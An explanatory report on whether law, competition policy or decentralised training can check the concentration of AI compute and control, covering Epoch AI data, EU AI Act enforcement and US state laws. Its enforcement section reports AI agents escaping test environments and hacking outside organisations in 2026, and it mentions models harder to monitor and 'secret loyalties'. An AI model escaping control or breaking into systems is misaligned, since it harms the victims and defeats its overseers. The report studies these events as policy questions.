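# Can regulation or decentralised computing check concentrated power over AI?

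## What concentrated power over AI is, and what could check it

Concentrated power over AI is the control that a few companies, and increasingly the governments they deal with, hold over the most capable AI systems, the computing power behind them, and most of the money that pays for both. The best-known chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on *frontier models*, which are among the most capable models at a given time. Some proposals would limit this control through law, using rules written for AI, competition law, taxes or public ownership of shares. Others rely on engineering, and would train models on machines that belong to many separate owners or publish finished models for anyone to download. Judging these proposals requires knowing what the companies control, which depends on how they make a frontier model.

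### From chips to answers

Frontier models are trained on chips that specialise in multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers measure the computing power, or *compute*, used to train a model in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Few companies design such chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who holds it, tracks the sales of six: Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. Few companies buy the chips in bulk, either. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI, which relies on this figure to work out who owns the chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the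 most, thanks mainly to chips of its own design.

A *cluster* is thousands of chips joined by very fast links so that they can train one model together. Clusters sit in data centres, and the industry measures a data centre's size by its electrical power in megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Roughly one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the true order of the three sites could be different. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should overtake them all in 2028, at about 2,263 megawatts.

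Ownership of data centres is concentrated, but no single data centre dominates. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle held about 300,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), less than 2% of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

A *training run* turns this hardware into a model. The model consists of *weights*, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and at the start they hold random values. The cluster feeds in text, lets the model predict the next *token* (a short word or part of one), compares the prediction with the real text, and shifts the weights a little so that the next prediction comes out closer. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. As a rule of thumb, the total compute is six operations per weight per token:

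training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. In its table of leading models, Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 8,000 times as much, though Epoch AI marks the figure as speculative.

Once training ends, anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model to produce answers, which is called *inference*. Most leading developers keep their weights secret, run the model in data centres and sell the answers by the token. Others publish the weights, which makes the model *open-weight*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference, for around one billion users, and research and training. Within research and training, most of the compute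 in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. An inspector who monitored only the final runs would therefore miss most of the compute use.

The developers who hold the weights often don't own the chips. Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, and its *AI Chip Owners* traced who supplied it.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
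|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI itself |

The ranges around these medians are wide (for Google DeepMind, 1.0 to 2.5 million), so either OpenAI or Google could be first. Together the five used about 6.1 million, a little under two fifths of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI believes were in operation worldwide. Much of the rest was used to choose advertisements and videos for people's feeds, or to serve other customers of the cloud companies, which rent out computing power.

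Whether a company can stay in this business depends on how much it can spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up company forecasts at the end of October and found that the four largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. Amazon alone accounts for about $220 billion. These figures include all capital spending, not just spending on AI. By comparison, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, much of it as rent to cloud companies. Even the largest spenders are now straining their finances. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

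The number of frontier developers depends on where one draws the line. The table shows a selection of five. Epoch AI found 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by about mid-2025, made by roughly a dozen developers, including Mistral in France and ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu in China. The group at the very top is smaller. Since 2023, American companies have built every model that led Epoch AI's composite index of capabilities, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The leaders do compete with each other. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. But most of the competing models run on hardware that belongs to a handful of owners.

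### Three kinds of power

Market power is the ability to set prices and terms, or to shut out a rival, because customers have no alternative. Cloud computing is the clearest example. Epoch AI judges that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are almost certainly the three largest AI clouds. They rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, offer those developers' models to their own customers, and build competing models. These developers therefore depend on their competitors for computing capacity and for part of their sales. How much power the cloud companies have over them depends on the alternatives, such as SpaceX, which now rents capacity to Anthropic and even to Google.

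The company that holds a model's weights controls what the model does. It decides what the model learns from, which requests it refuses, whose instructions come first and who gets access at all. It doesn't need market power to do this. Anthropic, for example, owns very little of its hardware but still decides how Claude behaves. This control matters more as people rely more on AI to sort information for them. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she worried less about the general public than about journalists and judges, who may soon have no other way to keep up with the volume of material. She also described "secret loyalties", where a developer could train a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to serve everyone's.

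The third kind is political power gained through AI. Hadshar argues that running a giant company, invading a country or staging a coup requires the cooperation of thousands of people, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems can do the work, that need disappears. Anyone with enough money can then buy labour as fast as chips can run more copies of a model, without the slow hiring and quarrelling that limit human organisations. Like some oil states, a government that draws its revenue from AI companies no longer depends on its citizens' wages and taxes. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on how the country is run.

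Hadshar accepts the force of the objection that nearly everybody would lose by this, including much of today's elite, so a very broad coalition should stop it. But she replies that the change could come faster than institutions respond, that people might not recognise it in time, and that rising share prices could buy off many who would otherwise resist. All of this is a forecast that depends on AI coming to do most or all human work. If progress stopped at the level of late 2025, she would expect only moderate concentration, of the sort seen before in history.

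The distinction between the three kinds matters because a remedy can reduce one without affecting the others. A court that separates a cloud business from its parent company may lower the rent a developer pays, but it does not change the developer's control over its own weights. A government that nationalises a developer transfers control of the model from a private company to itself.

### What counts as a check

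A *check* on a holder of power is someone else's power to see, refuse, delay, punish or reverse what the holder does. A proposed measure must meet different requirements to provide each of these.

- To see is to find out what the holder is doing while it still matters. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP triggers a duty to report. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 112*, the developer should notify the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises makers of such models, at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The drafters reasoned that developers allocate compute well in advance and so know what is coming. They may not have long once a run starts: at the speed that Epoch AI assumes for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, a run passes 10²⁵ in a little over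 nine hours.
- To refuse is to withhold something that the holder needs. A cloud company can decline to rent out chips, an agency can deny a licence, and a soldier can disobey.
- To delay is to make the holder wait, for instance until outside testers have examined a model.
- To punish is to impose a cost afterwards, through fines, prosecution, lost votes or lost customers.
- To reverse is to undo the act: to dissolve a merger, restore someone's access, shut a model down. Nobody can reverse the release of open weights once other people have copied them.

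It matters a good deal who has the power to punish a company and what they want. Shareholders, for example, can act quickly. Chittum reports that in October 2026 Alphabet's share price fell almost 13% in a day, a loss of about $500 billion in market value, after its results fell short of expectations. But the shareholders were reacting to weak earnings, and they would probably not punish a company that profited from abusing its control over a model.

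Courts, parliaments and newspapers may also be too slow. They developed to check people who work at human speed, and Hadshar doubts that they will automatically keep up with institutions that run on AI. The power to punish an act is less useful if the act has already removed the people who could use that power.

### The central difficulty

Law can in principle supply all five powers, but only if the state can enforce it against some of the world's richest companies. That requires inspectors who understand the technology and officials who can halt a training run. A state with these abilities would also have much of what it needs to use AI for its own ends, from censorship to the AI-enabled coups that some researchers fear, so its power would need to be checked too.

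The most developed legal approach is *compute governance*, which means regulating AI by monitoring or controlling chips, clusters and training runs. Its practical appeal is that large data centres are easy to detect and belong to few owners, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, find the sites using satellite images, building permits and company statements, and sometimes infer a site's electrical power from its visible cooling equipment. But sites under about 100 megawatts are harder to find, and satellite images do not show which models a data centre is training. To learn that, a regulator needs the owner's records or the right to inspect the site.

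If thousands of people own the machines used for AI, no single owner has much power. In *decentralised training*, many owners' machines train one model together over the internet. In the pure form, which no project had reached when Kryś and colleagues described it, the machines coordinate among themselves, check one another's work and carry on when some drop out. But regulators would have no obvious site to inspect and nobody to order to stop. Participants wouldn't gain much of a veto either, because the network continues when one of them unplugs a machine.

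The same techniques also help developers who want to hide large training runs. A developer could use "compute structuring", which means splitting a run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a fragment below the reporting threshold.

Spreading computing across many sites disperses power only if the sites have different owners. Large companies already practise *multi-site training*, in which one owner trains a single model across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues expect this to reinforce the leaders' position, because it frees them from the limits of any one site's electricity supply. Training across separately owned machines is not yet a serious problem for regulation. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models, though they were growing about twentyfold a year. Rules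 that work through large data centres can therefore still reach frontier models, though they will become less effective for smaller models first.

Each side in this argument accepts a different risk. Regulators, led by the EU, prefer to leave development to a few visible companies and place legal duties on them. Advocates of public ownership want citizens to own part of the companies or the computers, through the state or a public fund, and so share in the profits and perhaps the decisions. Developers of decentralised training, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, want to pool enough machines to build collectively owned models that rival those of the large companies. The people who most fear state control object to any single government-led project. Some of them, including Hadshar, would rather have an international body contract with several competing developers,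 and would give legislatures, courts and journalists access to AI as good as the executive's.

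## Enforcing AI-specific law against the largest developers

A legal duty restrains a company only if an authority can enforce it. The authority has to learn that something went wrong, obtain documents and perhaps the model itself, prove a breach, impose a sanction and defend it in court. Even then, the company may pay the fine and carry on as before. The European Union has written the widest set of such powers into law, so its AI Act best shows how far a regulator can get.

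The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products, have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider must write technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Nobody could enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to do so through its AI Office. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that models that reached the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Whether a provider is in breach can therefore depend on when it released its model.

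### Learning of a breach

In mid-July 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps) escaped from OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes both cases. The two companies told the Commission about them before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

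The first step therefore worked, but it depended on the developers speaking up. The victim of a break-in may notice it and complain, but nobody outside the company will know about a worrying test result that the company keeps to itself.

The AI Office has other sources of information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on the models. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission called a special meeting of this panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. But customers and outside experts see little of what happens inside a developer's data centres.

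Campaigners for stricter enforcement complain mainly that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Several civil-society groups and researchers make this argument in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They want the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example on compute use and test results. The signatories have an interest in a stronger regulator, but the summer's incidents support their point.

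### Getting documents, and getting at the model

The Act gives the Commission three powers of increasing severity (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or the Scientific Panel raises an alert. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve.

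The Commission turned to its formal powers within weeks. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week, and 29 August was a Saturday. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, that weekend.

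The August requests were simple in form, but a provider could not safely ignore them. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, they were titled "Simple request for information". EU officials often distinguish a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, from a request by formal decision, which it must answer. Mondaq describes this distinction for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but treats requests to model providers as a separate matter under Article 91. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with those requests. According to Euractiv, if a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a provider that ignores that one risks a fine.

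The Commission's requests fell into two groups. In the first, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission had picked developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. By 11 October it was reviewing the replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

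The questions about the summer's incidents came separately. According to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Constantin notes that her own outlet had not verified this. In November a Commission spokesperson confirmed a further round of requests. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

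If answers of this kind don't satisfy the Commission, it can ask for access to the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lays down the procedure. Access can include the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model and the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. It can match or exceed the access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logs that would record what the inspectors do. Otherwise, the provider could learn the test questions and prepare its model for them.

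The AI Office has few people to use this access. Before its powers took effect, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary answer, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, though the two counts may not cover the same jobs. The Office can hire outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any provider in the past 12 months. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies that make these models.

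### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Even if the Commission obtains everything it asks for about the attack on Hugging Face, it would still have to show that the Act applied. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. A Commission official gave a different reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during a test, but they become applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

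The lawyers have a good argument based on the law's wording. A provider places a model on the market by supplying it to someone, and an agent that breaks out on its own has not been supplied to anyone. If harm to a European company were enough to end the exemption, a developer could not know during a test whether the law applied, and courts dislike imposing penalties under rules that people could not have foreseen.

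The exemption does not, however, cover testing in real-world conditions, and an attack on a working company's servers looks more like the real world than a laboratory. But the drafters wrote that exception for planned trials, so an accident fits it poorly. The Commission can more easily point to the duty to notify it when a model crosses the compute threshold. That duty can arise before release, so the Act does apply to unreleased models in at least one respect. According to Arab48, Virkkunen has likewise said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

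Much may depend on which model was being tested. If the developer was already selling it in Europe, the duties to assess risks and keep the model secure already applied, and further testing should not suspend them. If nobody outside the company had yet used the model, the text better supports the lawyers' reading. If the courts agree with them, this is a serious gap, because the dangerous incidents of 2026 happened before any customer was involved. On 9 October Virkkunen spoke of incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well, according to Punto Informatico.

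### From a finding to a fine that holds

Before fining a provider, the European Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings, lets it see the evidence and gives it at least 21 days to respond. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must decide within five years of the conduct. The Commission can block a model from the market before opening proceedings, based on a first look at the evidence, if waiting would risk serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.

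The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling for a fine:

largest fine = €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher

Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% on fines for companies that refuse information or access. However, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, as published on ai-act-law.eu, puts refusals under the same 3% limit as every other breach.

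Press reports put OpenAI's revenue for 2025 at about $13 billion. That figure is unaudited. Taking it as turnover, the largest fine that the Commission could impose in 2026 is

0.03 × $13 billion ≈ $390 million

A decision in 2027 would presumably use 2026 turnover, and each additional $10 billion would raise the maximum fine by $300 million. For any company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum equals 11 days of revenue. For OpenAI, it also equals just under three days of its compute commitments for 2026. Below €500 million, the maximum is fixed at €15 million, so it takes a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is. A developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory owe 30% of it. On paper, then, the most powerful companies face the lowest maximum relative to their size, although the Commission must keep its fines proportionate and is unlikely to fine a small developer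 that heavily.

Whether a fine deters also depends on how likely it is. In the simplest model of deterrence, a company that cares only about money breaks a rule when

gain from the breach > probability of a fine × size of the fine

If OpenAI put the chance of the maximum fine at one in four, the expected cost would be about $98 million, or less than three days of its 2025 revenue. A developer that expects to gain a week's lead on a rival by skipping a safety test might well accept that cost.

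Another weakness is that enforcement is slow. The nearest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under it, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. It then had to defend the fine in court. Companies can also challenge an AI Act fine before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Big cases take a long time. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, and Intel finally defeated most of that decision in 2024. Frontier models hold the lead for only weeks, so by the time a court confirms a fine, the company will probably have retired the model.

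By early December 2026, no formal proceeding or fine against a model provider under these rules had become public, so the AI Act had been tested only as a means of obtaining information. That is not a failure in itself, since the powers were only four months old. The Commission also imposed no fine in the first year of the Digital Services Act, although Christoph argues that its early cases made platforms take that law more seriously.

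### What the American states can do

The United States has no comparable federal law, so states have begun passing their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and places its heaviest duties on those that earned over $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and describe each new frontier model on release. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

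SB 53 may reach further than the AI Act in one respect. The largest developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, so the law expressly covers models that haven't been released to customers. But its list of critical incidents is narrow. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone could fall outside both definitions.

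California also has much weaker means of investigating and punishing. SB 53 gives officials no power to test a model or take it off the market. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so OpenAI earned about $25,000 a minute in 2025 on the unaudited figure above:

$1,000,000 ÷ $25,000 per minute ≈ 40 minutes

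Alphabet takes in enough revenue to cover the same penalty in less than two minutes. Christoph estimates that 3% of its turnover exceeds €9 billion, which implies revenue of more than €300 billion a year. The attorney general would have to prove 390 separate violations, each penalised at the maximum rate, to match the largest fine OpenAI could face in Europe.

A small penalty can still be enough if complying costs little. Publishing a document or reporting an incident costs a large developer almost nothing, and a lawsuit by the state of California would be embarrassing as well as costly. But OpenAI's revenue averaged about $250 million a week in 2025, so the same $1 million penalty would not stop a company like it from releasing a model a week before its safety tests were complete.

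New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar design. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI took in $3 million every two hours on average in 2025. Illinois legislators have written their own frontier-AI bill, SB 315. The companies affected are largely the same in every state, so a developer may prefer to follow the strictest version everywhere. That gives a state some influence beyond its borders, but it doesn't help officials check whether the reports are true.

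### Washington

At the federal level, the existing tools come from consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission, which began an inquiry into leading AI developers in 2026, needs no AI law to compel companies to produce documents or to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that advertises a safety procedure and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers.

Punishment is difficult because the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. Instead, it obtains an order forbidding the practice, often by agreement, and can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. An order against an AI developer could therefore become a serious check in time, but only after the developer had broken the law, settled or lost the case, and then broken the order.

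Deception law is also relevant to the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies made commitments to the government. The accord is voluntary, so it cannot force companies to make commitments, and signatories can leave. It also creates no offence or penalty. But if a signatory tells customers it is keeping its commitments when it isn't, it makes a false statement about its product, which the Federal Trade Commission could pursue. The accord could therefore produce evidence for a later case.

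The federal government could also weaken the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that would for years have discouraged states from regulating AI. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that keep such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The administration needs a court to find the statute unconstitutional or contrary to federal law, or Congress to pass a law that overrides it.

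The elections of November 2026 made such an act less likely. Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, as Uuk reports, citing the Financial Times. The old Congress sits until early January 2027, when unpassed bills lapse and must be reintroduced. A Democratic majority has little reason to cancel state laws without replacing them with a federal one. But Trump can veto any strict federal bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers, so the bill would need substantial Republican support. For the next two years, the states will most likely keep their laws and Congress will add little, unless a bad enough incident changes Republicans' minds.

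### Would withdrawal or disclosure do more than a fine?

Defenders of these laws respond to calculations like those above by saying that fines are the smallest threat a developer faces. Losing the European market would hurt far more, they argue, and disclosure duties give information to customers, investors and journalists, who can damage a developer in ways a regulator cannot.

The first half of this is right about the money. If a share *s* of a company's revenue comes from the EU, a complete withdrawal costs it as much as the maximum fine after

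365 × 0.03 ÷ *s* days

If Europe supplied a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, an assumption made only for illustration, that would be about 55 days. The loss then continues for as long as the ban lasts, while a fine ends once the company has paid it. The Commission can also order a ban provisionally after a first look at the evidence, without waiting years for a final judgment. Virkkunen said in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, and she would presumably apply that principle.

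The Commission seems less likely to impose a ban on one of the largest developers. European businesses have built these models into their products, so a ban would interrupt their work as well as the developer's. Many would lobby against it, and the American government would probably treat it as an attack on an American company. The developer could also reduce the effect of a ban, for instance by offering Europeans an older model while keeping the new one for everyone else. And a ban would not restrict how the company uses the model in its own American data centres, where the incidents of 2026 began. The threat of a ban is weaker against a provider on whom a large part of the economy depends than against a small one whose customers can easily switch.

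A middle course would avoid most of these drawbacks. Under Article 93, a provider can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. Christoph points out that this resembles the settlements common in EU competition law. A developer might promise stricter isolation of its test environments and regular visits by outside evaluators. The Commission would get a change in conduct within months, and the company would avoid a finding that it broke the law. The AI Office has about 40 safety staff, so this may be the most it can achieve, although somebody would still have to check that the company kept its commitments.

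Disclosure is easier to demand than withdrawal, and it works even when officials are reluctant to act. The public learned of Anthropic's intrusions because Anthropic published them, and reporters, customers and rivals could then draw their own conclusions. But a duty to publish has limits, as the copyright requests show. A year after the rules began to apply, the Commission was still writing to more than 30 companies about missing training-data summaries or unanswered questions. Some of them may have had a lawful excuse, if their models dated from before August 2025. Even so, many developers evidently saw no urgent need to publish while nobody could punish them for not doing so.

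Outsiders also do not always use information as a regulator would hope. A customer who learns that a model broke into a company during a test may conclude that it is unusually capable. Investors care about safety when they expect lapses to cost them money. A published safety report will hurt a careless developer only if readers can tell it from a careful developer's report, and they cannot do that from the developers' own descriptions. Someone with access to the model has to check those descriptions. In Europe that is the AI Office, which can use its power under Article 92 but had not publicly done so by early December 2026.

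## Competition law and control of cloud, chips and distribution

AI laws such as the EU's and California's regulate how a developer behaves, but not how large it is or who owns it. Competition law can change both. Authorities can use it to stop a company from buying a rival, or to make a company sell part of its business or give competitors access to what it owns. If this works, developers can switch cloud companies when they are treated badly, and customers can switch developers.

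### Four instruments

Under merger control, companies must obtain clearance before a large deal closes, so delay hurts them more than it hurts the authority. In 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs other chipmakers license, for $40 billion. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. But merger control covers only deals, and the largest cloud companies grew mainly by building data centres and filling them with chips, which no competition authority has to approve.

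A court or legislature can also split a company. Once a cloud business and a model developer have different owners, the cloud business no longer gains by giving that developer better terms than it gives the developer's rivals. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a law that would separate AI from non-AI businesses. Courts rarely order companies to split. A judge ordered the break-up of Microsoft in 2000, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later.

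Forced sharing makes it easier for rivals to enter a dominant company's market while leaving its ownership unchanged. The company must give them data they cannot gather themselves, or open its technical interfaces so that their products work with its own (*interoperability*). Authorities can also forbid the company from giving its own products a better position than competing ones, for instance in search results (*self-preferencing*). Both remedies need constant supervision, because the company still runs the system its rivals depend on and has little reason to serve them well.

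In a conventional case, the authority must prove that a company dominates a market and has abused its position. The European Commission's guidelines of September 2026 treat dominance as unlikely below a market share of 40%, though possible where entry is difficult, according to Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has about 30% of the European market and Microsoft's Azure about 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*, so dominance would be hard to prove against either.

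The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids this difficulty. The Commission designates certain large platforms as "gatekeepers", which must follow a fixed list of duties, including sharing and equal treatment, even if no one has proved an abuse.

### Cloud money, chips and default settings

Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on these three partnerships, which together involved more than $20 billion. A year earlier, the agency had ordered the five companies to hand over information, which let its staff describe terms the companies had kept private.

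Much of the money returns to the investor, which Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big Tech-AI startup partnerships* calls "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which agrees to spend $8 billion of it on the investor's cloud. For a net $2 billion plus the cost of running the chips, the investor gets a stake in the developer and $8 billion in sales. The developer gets computing power it could not otherwise afford, but it can't take that work to a cheaper provider.

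Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned that such partnerships could lock developers in, deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI, and reveal sensitive information. The report was a study and contained no allegations of lawbreaking. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, dissented from part of it (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025) and became chair three days later. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke still considered the report's significance uncertain in August 2025 (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

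Merger control is poorly suited to these partnerships because a minority stake may not give the investor enough control to trigger a review. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority looked at all three and concluded by March 2025 that none qualified for a merger investigation.

In June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it provisionally considered AWS and Azure to be gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports. Neither service meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on other evidence, such as the high cost of switching providers. It also found that AI tools had become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. At the end of November, unnamed sources in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*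 said a final decision was weeks away. The companies would then have six months to comply.

Designation would make it easier for a developer to move its data and work to another cloud, but the developer might still be committed to spending money with its investor. Designation would also leave out Google. Microsoft objects to this, and for AI the objection is reasonable, because Google has only 14% of the global cloud market but owns the most AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate.

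Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, so they can resist Nvidia's price increases. Smaller buyers have less choice, and in a shortage Nvidia decides who waits. A competition authority can make fair supply a condition of approving a merger. China did this in 2020, when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment. In September 2025 its regulator said a preliminary investigation had found that Nvidia breached the conditions. But by then American export controls restricted what Nvidia could sell in China, so the dispute was also about trade.

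Developers also need to reach users, and most people keep the assistant that comes with their phone, browser or office software. Google builds Gemini into Android, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows and Office. The European consumer organisation BEUC accuses Microsoft of opening links in Edge and sending searches through Bing even when people have chosen another browser or search engine, according to Infobae's *Consumidores europeos acusan a Microsoft, Apple y Meta* (2026). Microsoft says it is working with the Commission to comply fully with the DMA. Meta blocked competing AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. In June 2026, before reaching a full decision, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access, according to Mayer Brown.

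### The American search case

The most important test so far is the US lawsuit over Google's payments for default placement. Google pays Apple billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine in the Safari browser. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had used such contracts to illegally maintain a monopoly. He decided on the remedy in September 2025.

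Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android, and he let it keep paying for default placement, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*. But he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to give competitors some of its raw search data, information on how people use its results, and a license to the results.

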